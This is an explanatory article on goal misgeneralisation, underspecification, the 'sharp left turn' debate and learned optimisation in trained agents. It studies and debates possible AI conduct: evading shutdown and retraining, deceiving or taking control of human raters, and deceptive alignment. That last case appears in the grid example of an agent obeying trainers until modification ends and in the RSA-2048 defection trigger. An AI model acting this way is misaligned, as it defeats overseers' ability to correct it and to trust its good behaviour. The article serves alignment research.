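# Capability generalisation and goal misgeneralisation in strongly optimised agents

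## How a trained agent can fail in new conditions

Capability generalisation is the extent to which a trained AI system's skills still work in situations unlike those of its training. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which the skills still work, but the system uses them to pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. Both terms come from research on agents, which are programs that choose one action after another, such as game players, robot controllers, and language models that can browse the web and run code. Developers can watch an agent closely during training, but they then release it into conditions that they could not fully reproduce beforehand. Researchers disagree about how much of the good behaviour persists in those conditions and what replaces the rest.

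### How reward selects a policy

Most of the agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning. The agent acts in an environment, a program or a person scores its behaviour with numbers called rewards, and a training procedure adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In a modern agent, the policy is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes those numbers. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definition of the training target as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

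REINFORCE, one of the earliest procedures of this kind, is a simple example. The agent plays an episode, such as one attempt at a maze, and the procedure adds up the rewards to get the return. For every action in the episode, it works out which small change to the parameters would have made that action more probable, and makes that change in proportion to the return. In symbols, the parameters move in the direction R · Σ ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, R is the return, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this makes actions more likely if they led to high returns and less likely if they led to low ones.

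The formula contains situations, actions and a total, but no goal. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* builds on this point. It argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal patterns produced the rewarded actions, so several quite different motivations can earn the maximum reward. Something other than reward therefore has to determine which of them the agent ends up with.

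### Why a good training score leaves the policy open

An agent is trained on a limited range of situations and later meets others, a change researchers call distribution shift. The shift can be large, as when a robot moves from a simulator to a street, or too slight for anyone to notice. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out that many features of the world stay constant throughout any training set, though nobody decided that they should. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its users were always happy to meet in restaurants.

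A shift in the data can do harm because two settings of a network's parameters can score equally well on the training data but produce different outputs on later data. Training ends with only one of them, and the training score gives no basis for choosing between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

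The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. The textbook model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. If it is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the counts as well as β = 1.2 with D = 1. The first pair predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second predicts about 1.5 per cent. In simulations, D'Amour and colleagues found fits whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

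This also happens with real data. The same team built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic data, all about equally accurate for the mainly British population they were trained on. Their accuracy varied widely on people from other backgrounds, and a model's rank on the British test barely predicted its rank on the other one (a correlation of 0.135). Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found something similar in 278 small language-model-style networks. They trained the networks on statements about the geography of an artificial world, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then taught each network a new task using cities from the same half of the map. Accuracy on questions that mixed the two halves ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although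 networks that never managed the mixed questions had fitted the training questions as well as the others.

Which solution an agent learns depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the training data equally well. This is often a preference for simpler solutions. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find a piece of cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left regardless of where the cheese was, then to head for the top left while collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and only in the last stage to go straight to the cheese. Reward eventually favoured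 this last policy, but it would not have done so if the cheese had always been in the corner.

Inductive bias is hard to predict from one experiment to the next. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape guided the agents' choices more strongly than colour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) had found the opposite in a similar test, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach a yellow line, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

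### A coin on a five-by-five grid

A toy example combines these ideas. It adapts a small grid experiment in which Langosco and colleagues compared the effects of moving the goal with those of moving the starting point.

Picture an empty grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and in training the coin always lies in the top right corner. The agent has eight moves, just enough to get from any square to any other, and it earns one point if it steps on the coin along the way. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. At least three policies earn the point every time:

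- Go to the coin, by a shortest route, wherever it lies.
- Go to the far corner: move right until the wall, then up. The coin plays no part.
- Repeat the memorised moves. For each square along the bottom edge and up the right-hand edge, the policy holds the move that worked in training. The other 16 squares never came up, so its output there is an accident of the starting parameters. Suppose that the output is "left".

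If the coin is now placed at random on one of the 24 squares other than the start, the coin-seeker still scores every time. The corner-seeker and the memoriser both walk their usual route, which covers 8 of those 24 squares, so each picks up the coin by accident in a third of the episodes.

In the next test, the coin is back in its corner and the agent starts on any of the other 24 squares. The corner-seeker reaches the coin every time. The memoriser reaches it from the 8 squares on its old route. From the other 16, it goes left, hits the wall and stays stuck until its moves run out.

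| Share of episodes with the coin collected | As in training | Coin moved | Start moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the far corner | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Repeat the memorised moves | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The memoriser with a new start shows capability misgeneralisation, in which an agent fails in new situations because its skills break down. The corner-seeker with a moved coin shows goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays skilled but acts towards a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make much the same distinction informally in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, and others have defined it mathematically. In the corner-seeker's case, the intended goal is the coin and the corner is a proxy goal, meaning one that goes together with the intended goal in training but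 may not later. The corner is also the agent's behavioural objective, the goal that best explains what it does, whether or not the agent represents that goal internally.

A low score alone does not reveal which failure has occurred. Two agents both scored one third, but one crossed the grid without a wrong step and the other spent most of its episodes pressed against a wall. Watching the agent is not always enough either. In the test with the moved coin, the corner-seeker and the memoriser make the same moves, and only changing the starting position distinguishes them. An experimenter who suspects goal misgeneralisation therefore also has to measure how often the agent reaches the proxy goal in conditions where memorised moves would fail, and has to know how often an agent that ignores the coin would run into it anyway. Langosco and colleagues estimated this base rate for one of their video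 games by treating the coin as invisible.

The two failures also need different remedies. If the designers varied the start during training, the memoriser would lose most of its points and reward would select against it, but the corner-seeker would still score perfectly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training situation "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. Every start on the grid is non-distinguishing as long as the coin stays in its corner. Adding a few distinguishing episodes may not be enough. With a randomly placed coin in one training episode out of a hundred, the corner-seeker would still average 0.993 points, so a training run that stops within one per cent of a perfect score could end with the corner-seeker. This need not happen;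 in the video game just mentioned, random coins in 2 per cent of the training levels already helped a great deal.

### Wrong reward, or right reward and wrong goal

Reward misspecification, an older and better-known problem, can look the same from outside. It occurs when the reward itself favours unwanted behaviour. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball with a claw and was rewarded by people watching through a camera. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* for rewards from a learned model. The model rewarded states that were likely to lead to real points, such as being on the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

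One can tell the two problems apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. As Langosco and colleagues explain, the behaviour scores well under misspecification and badly under goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the designers of the grid had given the point for reaching the top right corner. The corner-seeker would then get a full score wherever the coin lay, and the fault would be in the reward. In fact they gave the point for reaching the coin, so the corner-seeker's score drops to a third, and the fault is that no training episode separated the coin from the corner. Shah and colleagues describe this as the difference between incorrect and underspecified feedback. A flawed reward makes training favour other goals over the intended one. Under a correct reward, the intended goal and its proxies can score equally well in training, so inductive bias and chance determine which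 one the agent learns.

The check works only if someone knows what the reward would have been, and with human raters that can be unclear. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model, on human ratings to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked about stealing from a grocery store, it gave detailed tips. Shah and colleagues speculate that few harmful requests came up in training, in which case "give an informative answer" would have fitted the ratings as well as the intended goal did. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues left the case open, and it suggests that a misgeneralised goal may be hard to distinguish from a faulty reward outside simple grid environments.

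### The dispute over "true optimisers"

Nothing so far depends on how the agent works inside. The corner-seeker may follow two rules of thumb, moving right if possible and otherwise up. Or it may be an optimiser in the strict sense, which has an internal map of the grid and searches possible routes for one that ends in the corner. On the empty grid, both versions reach the corner from every start. If inner walls are added that form a dead end, the rule-following agent runs into it and stops, while the optimiser finds a way round and reaches the wrong place as competently as before. It is disputed whether a system that is not a true optimiser is therefore safer, because it would be more likely to break down than to pursue a wrong goal through obstacles. There are four main positions.

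One view is that an agent's skills carry over to more new situations than the intended goal does, so greater capability makes its mistakes about the goal more harmful. Another, which dates to 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that the danger comes from trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal they represent. A third view, which conflicts with both, is that capable systems will mostly fail inconsistently, making errors that vary from one attempt to the next and do not amount to pursuing any goal. Some also hold that a system need not be an optimiser to be dangerous, because a large enough set of rules of thumb can cause harm competently without any search.

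## The view that skills carry over further than the intended goal

The best-known advocates of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". A system is "aligned" in this sense if it pursues what its designers want. Soares developed the view in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), and their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents a version of it to general readers. If this is right, good behaviour in weaker systems is poor evidence that stronger ones will behave well.

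### Beliefs get corrected, goals do not

According to this argument, an agent's errors can show up in almost any environment. An agent with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and an agent with a bad plan fails to get what it was after. The training procedure, or the agent itself, can use either error to improve. Corrections from tasks that look very different also tend to agree, since careful reasoning in physics, for example, is much like careful reasoning in engineering. Soares compares good reasoning to a well that a system slides into from many starting points.

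Goals get no such correction. When the coin has moved, the corner-seeker on the five-by-five grid still reaches the corner, and nothing it observes on the way conflicts with wanting to be there. Yudkowsky adds that there is roughly one right answer about what the environment is like, whereas an agent could reflect on its aims for a long time and settle on any of a great many consistent sets of aims. In Soares's picture, the agent's goal is a free parameter of the well.

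The last step in the argument is that the mismatch gets worse as an agent becomes more capable. A more capable agent has more options, and some of them serve a proxy goal but not the intended goal, even if the two used to go together. Soares expects this problem to become acute when systems begin to work well in domains far from their training, a moment he calls the "sharp left turn". He says it does not require an AI that rewrites itself, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

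Soares illustrates the turn with an imaginary company called OpenMind, whose staff train an AI in many video games and simulations. They teach it to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in *Minecraft*, and to answer moral questions correctly. All of this works, and they conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities increase sharply. The training that cured it of wishful thinking carries over to the new conditions, but the training that made it accept shutdown does not. Soares explains that wishful thinking and being shut down both get in the way of almost any goal, so a capable agent has a reason to keep the first lesson and work around the second. The general claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to survive and gather resources is known as instrumental convergence.

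This account depends on the system already reasoning about how to reach its goals. An agent that only follows rules of thumb might keep the habit of accepting shutdown, or lose it at random.

### A planner with a biased reward model

Ngo and colleagues illustrate the last step with an agent that plans using two learned models. A transition model predicts the situation that follows each action, and a reward model estimates how good each situation is. The agent imagines many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the one with the highest total estimated reward. A better transition model should reduce capability misgeneralisation, because fewer plans will fail. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model can increase goal misgeneralisation, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

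For example, suppose plan A is certain to work and is worth 10, and the reward model correctly scores it at 10. Plan B is harmful, worth −50 if it works and 0 if it fails, but the reward model mistakenly scores its success at 12. The agent's transition model gives B a 20 per cent chance of working, so the agent values B at 2.4 and chooses A. The designers then improve the transition model, which correctly raises B's chance to 90 per cent, and leave the reward model unchanged. The agent now values B at 10.8 and chooses it. The more accurate forecast has therefore lowered the real expected result from 10 to −45.

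The example proves that better prediction can make outcomes worse, but not that it usually will. It assumes that the transition model improves while the reward model stays fixed, and much of the critics' disagreement is about whether this happens in training.

### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares cite human history as evidence that skills carry over further than the intended goal. Yudkowsky calls it the one known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. Natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, both directly and through its relatives. Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, but in their surroundings hunger, love and sexual desire led to much the same behaviour as pursuing it would have. When humans later became able to understand fitness, they did not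 adopt it as their aim. Their skills carried over to conditions unlike any in their past, and even took them to the Moon, but their behaviour drifted away from what selection had favoured, as the invention of contraception and calorie-free sweeteners shows. Yudkowsky stresses that human desires did not separate from fitness with the arrival of farming, but only later, in a short burst caused by modern technology.

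The analogy is central to the 2025 book, which devotes a chapter to it called "You Don't Get What You Train For". It has drawn more criticism than any other part of the argument. The most detailed criticism is Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

Pope first attributes the abrupt growth of human abilities to culture, which removed an enormous bottleneck. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies. If a brain makes two small learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Even if culture saves only one part in ten thousand of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope argues that AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into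 one long training run instead of spreading it over millions of short lives.

Pope also objects to the analogy's conclusion about goals. The analogy treats ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment, but nobody alive today learned in the ancestral environment. Each brain starts afresh and learns from the world around it, so ancient and modern humans are two training runs on different data. The difference between human desires and what selection favoured is therefore little evidence about whether one trained network will keep its goal when conditions change. To repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to build a learning process inside another, leave human aims out of what the inner one learns from, give it billions of times more computing power than the outer one, and leave it unsupervised.

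*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* objects to the comparison itself, arguing that training a model is less like natural selection than the book suggests. Like AI developers, breeders have a purpose, look at the animals they produce and can change course when a litter turns out badly. Breeding is therefore a fairer comparison for developers, although no breeder has yet produced an animal more intelligent than a human.

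Quintin Pope holds that once we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and see that AI development lacks it, we should stop citing evolution altogether. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that hardly any argument from past cases would survive that standard. The reply is fair, but it shows only that evolution can count as evidence, not that the evidence is strong.

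The AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, gives a better defence by conceding much of Pope's case. He agrees that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons, and replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev, who builds the first modern humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to leave many descendants, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa, finds that they behave as she hoped, and goes away. When she returns today, their brains and drives are the same, but people are playing video games indoors, taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, and using hormonal contraception. Almost nobody is bidding their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor, as people would if they wanted descendants above all. Ev chose the drives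 and the learning method herself, so the story does not depend on how natural selection works. Her design failed because humans kept inventing new situations in which it had not been tested.

Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace see human history as closer to a success for Ev, since people have not died out, most of them still want children, and their descendants might yet settle other planets. He replies that whether it was a success depends on exactly what Ev wanted, and that her surprise is what should worry AI developers. He also grants that Ev was absent for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems, look inside them and step in. This is a large concession, because it means the analogy applies mainly to systems that people leave alone for a long time.

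Byrnes disputes Pope's claim that without some new source of training data there is no reason to expect a sudden jump in generality. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, because they produce ideas, discard the inconsistent ones, and build on the rest. In January 2025 Byrnes judged that no public AI model did all of this to any significant degree, and noted that none had yet proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. AI systems have since proved such conjectures, but his criterion also requires a system to retain what it works out and keep building on it without people.

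### Does anything correct the goal?

Other critics accept that agents learn about the world from the world itself, but argue that their goals are also corrected, because developers reward and penalise behaviour throughout training. Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin* that this feedback comes from human raters, who make systematic mistakes and can be fooled. A system that learned to maximise ratings would have learned those mistakes too, and if it were powerful enough, it would score highest by deceiving the raters or taking control of the ratings.

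Ramana Kumar's *Will capabilities generalise more* (2022) collects arguments for and against this view. One is that nobody has found a source of feedback that would be safe for an AI to maximise. In the discussion around it, the alignment researcher Alex Turner replies that nobody needs one, because an AI is not necessarily trying to maximise its feedback. When developers penalise a model for lying, the penalty changes the model so that it is less likely to lie in similar situations. The model may have learned to be honest where a human would lie, or it may have learned something quite alien. Turner thinks the useful question is which rewards and penalties reliably produce which ways of thinking.

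This removes one route to disaster, since an agent that does not want high ratings has no reason to seize control of them, but it does not remove the asymmetry between skills and goals. Yudkowsky also denies that training on an exact objective puts that objective inside the agent, and he fears the sort of outcome Turner calls "something quite alien". Turner's framing does allow that an agent that came to care about the intended goal early on would have a reason to protect it through later training, because losing it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. However, an agent that had picked up a proxy would have the same reason to protect the proxy.

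Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He cites a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on training language models from human feedback, that the reward model, which judges answers, usually generalises better than the policy, which produces them. Millidge thinks this holds widely because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. In language models, the part that scores answers is often a small addition to a large network, sometimes a single layer, which suggests that the network already represents most of the information needed for scoring. An agent that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also safely assume that it is bad, but it has no such simple rule when it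 is unsure how to achieve something.

Byrnes has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. He uses this example to illustrate the optimists' point that preferences can extend well beyond abilities. If that is true of AI systems, the planner with the biased reward model is a misleading example, because the knowledge that improves its forecasts would also improve its judgements.

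Millidge's argument is weakest where it moves from judging what people value to wanting it. He has good evidence that language models can tell what people value, but the MIRI writers never predicted otherwise. Soares wrote in 2022 that models' ability to answer moral questions as well as other questions was not much evidence either way. People understand what natural selection favoured but are not motivated by it. Millidge's argument therefore helps only if training connects the system's actions to its good judgement of human values, and he says he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent that does not choose its actions by explicit planning.

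*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the fullest recent restatement of the pessimistic side and addresses this gap between knowing and wanting. It describes a hypothetical model that has picked up two flaws in training. One is a false rule of thumb that the answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. The other is a liking for making people psychologically dependent on it, which it acquired because flattery had pleased its raters. When the model is put to work, the false rule soon causes visible failures, such as broken code or a simulated bridge that behaves oddly in a storm, and the model traces the error and stops trusting the rule. The liking causes no such failures. The model may notice it and even decide to change it, but it will make that decision using its existing values, which include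 the liking. According to the essay, humans behave in the same way. Adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers but spoils maths tests, so people learn to calm themselves. People also use contraception, which defeats the evolutionary purpose of sex, but hardly anyone tries to correct that.

The essay also argues that sloppy training still teaches skill. If engineers meant to train a model on weather records but fed it the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it would still learn something. A mistake in training values brings no similar benefit. A model with the right values might even score worse than a flatterer, because it would not tell raters whatever they most wanted to hear. This argument is about reward misspecification, so it does not show that a correct reward would produce the wrong goal. The logarithm argument does bear on goal misgeneralisation, and it is the best version of the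 asymmetry so far, because it does not rely on evolution and makes a prediction that researchers could test. The essay acknowledges one exception to it. A model that wanted to have the values its trainers intended would treat a stray liking as an error, just as it treats the logarithm rule. The essay replies that trainers would first have to instil that wish, and cleanly enough for it to override the model's other wishes.

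### Proxies under strong optimisation

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) try to give a mathematical basis for the claim that more optimisation makes a mismatch worse. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They begin with the common belief that a trained model satisfies its training objective, which they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. A model never fully does so, for three reasons. A network of limited size cannot represent the best possible solution (approximation error), a finite set of training data differs from the world (estimation error), and training stops before it reaches the best solution available (optimisation error). Estimation error matters most here because it changes the target itself, as when the coin always lies in the corner. The objective the designers wrote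 down is also only an approximation of what they want.

Let G be how well a candidate model serves the designers' real goal, let M be its score on the proxy used in training, and let ξ = M − G be the gap between them. Strong optimisation means keeping only the models with the highest M. Maier and colleagues rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, in which the effect on G depends on the tails of G and ξ, meaning how common their extreme values are. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme values of ξ, harder selection keeps helping. If extreme values of ξ are more common, harder selection becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the expected value of G falls without limit.

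Suppose a test exactly measures the true quality of 999 in every 1,000 candidates, and their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining candidate has found a way to fool the test, and scores 100 despite having a true quality of 0. Picking at random from the best-scoring tenth gives an average quality of about 9.4, but picking from the best-scoring thousandth gives an average of 0, because everyone in that group is a cheat. Strong selection on the test therefore fails, even though the test is accurate for 99.9 per cent of candidates and milder selection works well.

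Maier and colleagues need several assumptions to turn these results into a warning about real systems. The theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, and nobody has shown that real training produces one of the harmful ones. Nobody can check this directly, because measuring ξ would require a formula for what people really want. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" because a proxy leaves many things unconstrained and the gap can grow along any of them. That is a judgement, and someone who shares Millidge's view of how well networks learn human values would judge differently. Maier and colleagues also assume instrumental convergence, which they need to conclude that people lose control and not just that optimisation stops helping. The failure of the Objective Satisfaction Assumption adds little to the argument by itself, since a single misclassified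 photograph is enough to falsify that assumption.

The claim that survives is conditional. Optimising an imperfect proxy hard enough can undo the gains from milder optimisation, and no one can tell in advance where the turning point lies. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimisation, for instance by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. Millidge accepts something close to the conditional claim. He warns that a policy trained directly against a reward model without restraint could find any exploitable flaws in it, particularly when the policy is much larger than the reward model.

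### What would tell the two sides apart

The behaviour of current chatbots is limited evidence for or against this view. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not change his mind. He named a few things that might, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He could not specify the thresholds but hoped to recognise them when he saw them. He also admitted that, on his model, people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, and called this inconvenient. It also makes the claim hard to assess, because his model predicts reassuring evidence right up to the disaster, so that evidence neither supports nor weakens it.

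Pope's prediction is easier to check. He listed eight alignment techniques, including training from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better use of computing power and of high-quality text. He expected no pair of them to interfere catastrophically. If techniques developed for one generation of models keep working on the next, that supports Pope. It is weaker evidence against Soares, because most of the eleven advances make training cheaper or more efficient, and none gives a system the independence that he and Byrnes have in mind.

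Byrnes traces much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to the kind of AI each side imagines. The optimists imagine people checking an AI's work at nearly every step and stating their preferences as new options appear, while the pessimists imagine an AI that discovers new options for itself over a long period. Each side may be right about the case it imagines. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly distinguishes situations where people can check a model's behaviour by reading what it did from those where they cannot, and places current models in the first, safer category.

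One way to test this view before anyone crosses that line is to turn the Goodfire example into an experiment. Researchers would give a model a false rule of thumb and an unwanted preference, let it work for a long time on tasks with feedback from the world but none from people, and then measure how much of each remained. If the asymmetry holds, the rule should fade and the preference should stay. If both faded at similar rates, the argument would lose its main support.

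Researchers could also look for a trend across successive systems as they learn more on their own. They would record task success separately from pursuit of the intended goal, in situations where that goal and its likely proxies call for different actions. Experiments with small maze and video-game agents have already shown that an agent can stay skilled without pursuing the intended goal, but not whether the gap between success and pursuit of the goal grows with ability. If the gap widened as systems became more independent, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. If pursuit of the intended goal held steady over long stretches of unsupervised work while success rose, that would support Pope and Millidge.

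## The view that the danger lies in learned search for a goal

Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with agents that already reason about how to reach their goals. Developers seldom write such reasoning into a network, so it would usually have to come from training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how that could happen. The danger it describes is a network that learns to search for ways to achieve a goal that nobody chose. If that is the main danger, a network that does not search ought to be safer.

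### Optimised for a task, or optimising for a goal

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through options, such as actions, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. A route planner on a phone qualifies because it compares routes by a stored measure such as travel time. The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, so good results alone do not make a system an optimiser.

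The standard illustration is a bottle cap, which Daniel Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, credits largely to the researcher Abram Demski. The cap stops water from spilling or evaporating, but it compares no options. Its designer did the optimising, by looking for a shape that would hold water. Someone who judged only by effects might still call the cap an optimiser. Filan's other example is his liver. It would be odd to say that it is maximising his bank balance, even though he would soon earn nothing if it stopped working and it is hard to think of any change to it that would make him much richer. Filan wanted a definition of an optimiser that people could apply by reading a program before they ran it, and later wrote that he knew of none that succeeded. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that no general and precise definition exists.

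The same distinction applies to neural networks. Training an image classifier involves searching through possible parameter settings for those that produce few errors, but the classifier itself does not usually search for anything. If training finds settings that make the network run a search of its own, the network is a learned optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues coined the word "mesa-optimiser" for this, from what they give as the Greek for "below". The term refers to the whole network, described by the algorithm it runs, and not to a smaller agent inside it.

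In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition of an optimiser is not based on behaviour. A network that searches and one that follows rules of thumb could behave identically throughout training, in which case inductive bias determines which one training produces. To estimate which one the bias favours, researchers need to know what an optimiser looks like inside.

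### Two objectives that agree until conditions change

A learned optimiser involves two objectives. Programmers specify the training objective, such as a reward. The learned objective is whatever the network uses to compare its options, and training keeps it because it led to good scores. Once training ends, the network's actions no longer depend on the training objective.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things earn the same reward. The agent then faces mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It might go to the doors, competently find its way to the red objects or, according to a footnote, fail to get anywhere. An agent that goes for the red objects makes the same mistake as the corner-seeker on the five-by-five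 grid, but because it works out a new route in each maze, it can pursue the wrong goal through mazes unlike any it has seen.

The paper calls this mismatch between the learned objective and the training objective the "inner alignment" problem. It separates this from the "outer alignment" problem, a mismatch between the training objective and what the programmers want, which includes reward misspecification.

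An optimiser can also behave well because it is mistaken. In another of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot has the goal of minimising the total amount of stuff in existence and falsely believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans until it learns that the dirt still exists. This resembles the case of the planner with the biased reward model, where a more accurate forecast made the outcome worse.

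### When good behaviour is a strategy

The most serious case in the paper is "deceptive alignment", in which a learned optimiser behaves as its trainers want because doing so serves a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it. The system's objective must extend beyond the next training update, so that it has a reason to avoid changes to that objective. It must understand that training selects for a particular objective and have some idea what it is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

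"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the incentive with a three-by-three grid. The trainers want the agent to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the trainers can modify the agent only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, they change its objective and it never goes there again. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that knew all this would therefore do what the trainers wanted until training ended.

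A deceptive agent would undermine the remedy of adding training episodes that separate the intended goal from its proxies, because it would do what the trainers wanted in all of them. It could also wait for a signal that trainers cannot produce. On AXRP, Hubinger repeated alignment researcher Paul Christiano's example of an agent that misbehaves only once it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for present computers to factor. The agent could easily check the factors, but trainers could not test how it responds to them because they cannot find them.

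Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. They also note that a deceptive agent that uses computation to look for chances to defect has less left for its task, so limited computing time could favour an agent that has the intended goal. They do not know how large this effect would be.

### Why training might produce search

Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network can learn to do so without learning to search. The case for learned search is stronger when tasks vary widely, because a rule of thumb has to work in every situation the network may meet, while a search only has to find a good action in the present one.

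Hubinger and colleagues express this in a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Suppose there are N kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, and it costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of searching whenever it runs. Training divides what remains among the N kinds of situation, so each one benefits from

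(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. The best design is the x that makes this sum largest. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. For illustration, let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be x², so that stronger searchers are disproportionately expensive to build:

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation, rules only | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
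| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 10 | 505 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are two kinds of situation, but with 200, it is best to devote all of the training to building the searcher. The authors admit that the model makes questionable simplifications, and the most doubtful is that no two situations share a policy. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. If tasks overlap that much, the effective N may be small.

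The paper's other main argument is that compression can favour search. Turn-by-turn directions through a long maze take up a lot of space, whereas a general program for finding paths is short and works in every maze. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce the general program even when it only ever uses one maze. Tasks that involve people might also favour search, because people often plan, and machinery for predicting their plans might also be usable for planning. Memory might favour search too, because a system that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a search.

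Other considerations make learned search less likely. Training improves a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be useless, so training may be unable to build a complete one while raising the score at each step. A penalty on running time also favours ready-made rules over search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the chance of learned search by training many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything. In 2021 Hubinger guessed that most trained systems did not use learned search. He expected that even OpenAI Five, a group of agents that played the video game *Dota 2* at a professional level, was mostly a collection of rules of thumb.

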